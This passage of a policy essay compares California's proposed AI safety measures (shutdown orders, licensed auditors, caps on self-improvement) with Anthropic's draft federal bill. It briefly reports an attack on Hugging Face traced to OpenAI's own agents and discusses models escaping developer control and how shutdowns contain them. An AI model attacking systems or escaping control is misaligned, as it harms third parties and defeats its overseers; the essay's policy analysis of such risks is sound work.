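The evidence dilemma differs by risk. Experts still have to judge how much help with biology is too much, and a threshold written into a statute could easily be wrong. Disclosure is a defensible start there, as long as somebody checks the results. For the containment of agents, the evidence already exists, and waiting for more means more victims. Some companies have done a lot to fix the problem, and companies may say they have already fixed it, but OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after the attack. A law would also bind companies that have not yet had an incident of their own.

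### California's proposals

Newsom's order led to a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which California's Government Operations Agency prepared with the state's emergency office and four outside experts. The governor released it on 18 November 2026. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations:

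- The state, instead of each company, would set baseline standards for safety.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would need verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

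State baselines would remove the main weakness of SB 53, because a company could no longer avoid a duty by leaving it out of its framework. Requiring checks during training would also restore a provision that the enacted laws dropped. According to Johnson, the panel also recommends that the state license the auditors and consider assigning them to companies, that companies report critical incidents within 48 hours, and that whistleblower protection extend to contractors and former employees.

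UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, relaying an Anadolu Agency report, describes how a shutdown order would work. To issue one, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, which might mean cutting off the model's internet access without shutting it down. They would lift the order when the danger had passed, and the emergency office would then investigate.

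Johnson reports that the power to order a shutdown is meant for a company that refuses to contain its own system. It would have done little in July, because the attack on Hugging Face ended a week before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and until then officials would not have known which company to give the order to. Once OpenAI knew, it acted without an order. Shutdown orders are useful only with good monitoring and fast reporting, and they can't stop models whose weights other people have downloaded.

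A cap on self-improvement would be the most far-reaching of these powers because it would let the state limit development before the resulting model exists. To set a cap, officials need a measurable quantity. The panel recommends that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. That is a sensible start, but a cap based on this figure alone would miss any important design idea that a model contributed using very little computing power.

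The recommendations are not law and need legislation, which legislators can introduce from 7 December. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bills that pass.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes it as an early, private draft. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce. In the policy framework behind the draft, the rules apply to developers of very large models if the developers earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending threshold would cover high-spending start-ups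 without revenue, which SB 53 excuses from writing a framework.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. SB 53's list also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. No recent incident has caused damage on that scale, as Baker Botts notes, but the draft's test is foreseeable risk, so officials could block a model before it caused any damage.

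Even then, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, no other federal agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use on its own authority.

Anthropic has an interest in that clause. It had to suspend access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored access on 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The draft seems to rule out another such suspension without a judge's approval. After that experience, Anthropic has a fair reason to want a court involved, because officials with the power to stop models can use it for political ends, but it is also one of the companies the law would regulate.

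The draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* says this contradicts Anthropic's June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Anthropic could answer that its bill would be that strong law, but this is open to dispute. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a bill. The Associated Press reported that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed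 on 29 September, is voluntary and creates no legal duty.

California's proposal and Anthropic's draft both involve a judge, and the main difference is that California's keeps the model off until the judge decides, while Anthropic's leaves it on. Suppose the decision takes three days and the model earns $10 million a day. Switching it off would then cost the company $30 million. If the feared harm is $1 billion of damage, switching it off first is worthwhile when the chance of that harm during the three days is above 3%. Officials with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe would presumably put the chance much higher.

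The calculation leaves out customers who depend on the model, whose losses could exceed the company's, and assumes that officials judge the evidence honestly. Judges can also grant emergency orders within hours, which would narrow the gap between the two schemes. But an agent can do a lot of damage in that time, so California's order of events is better in a true emergency, provided a court reviews the decision quickly.
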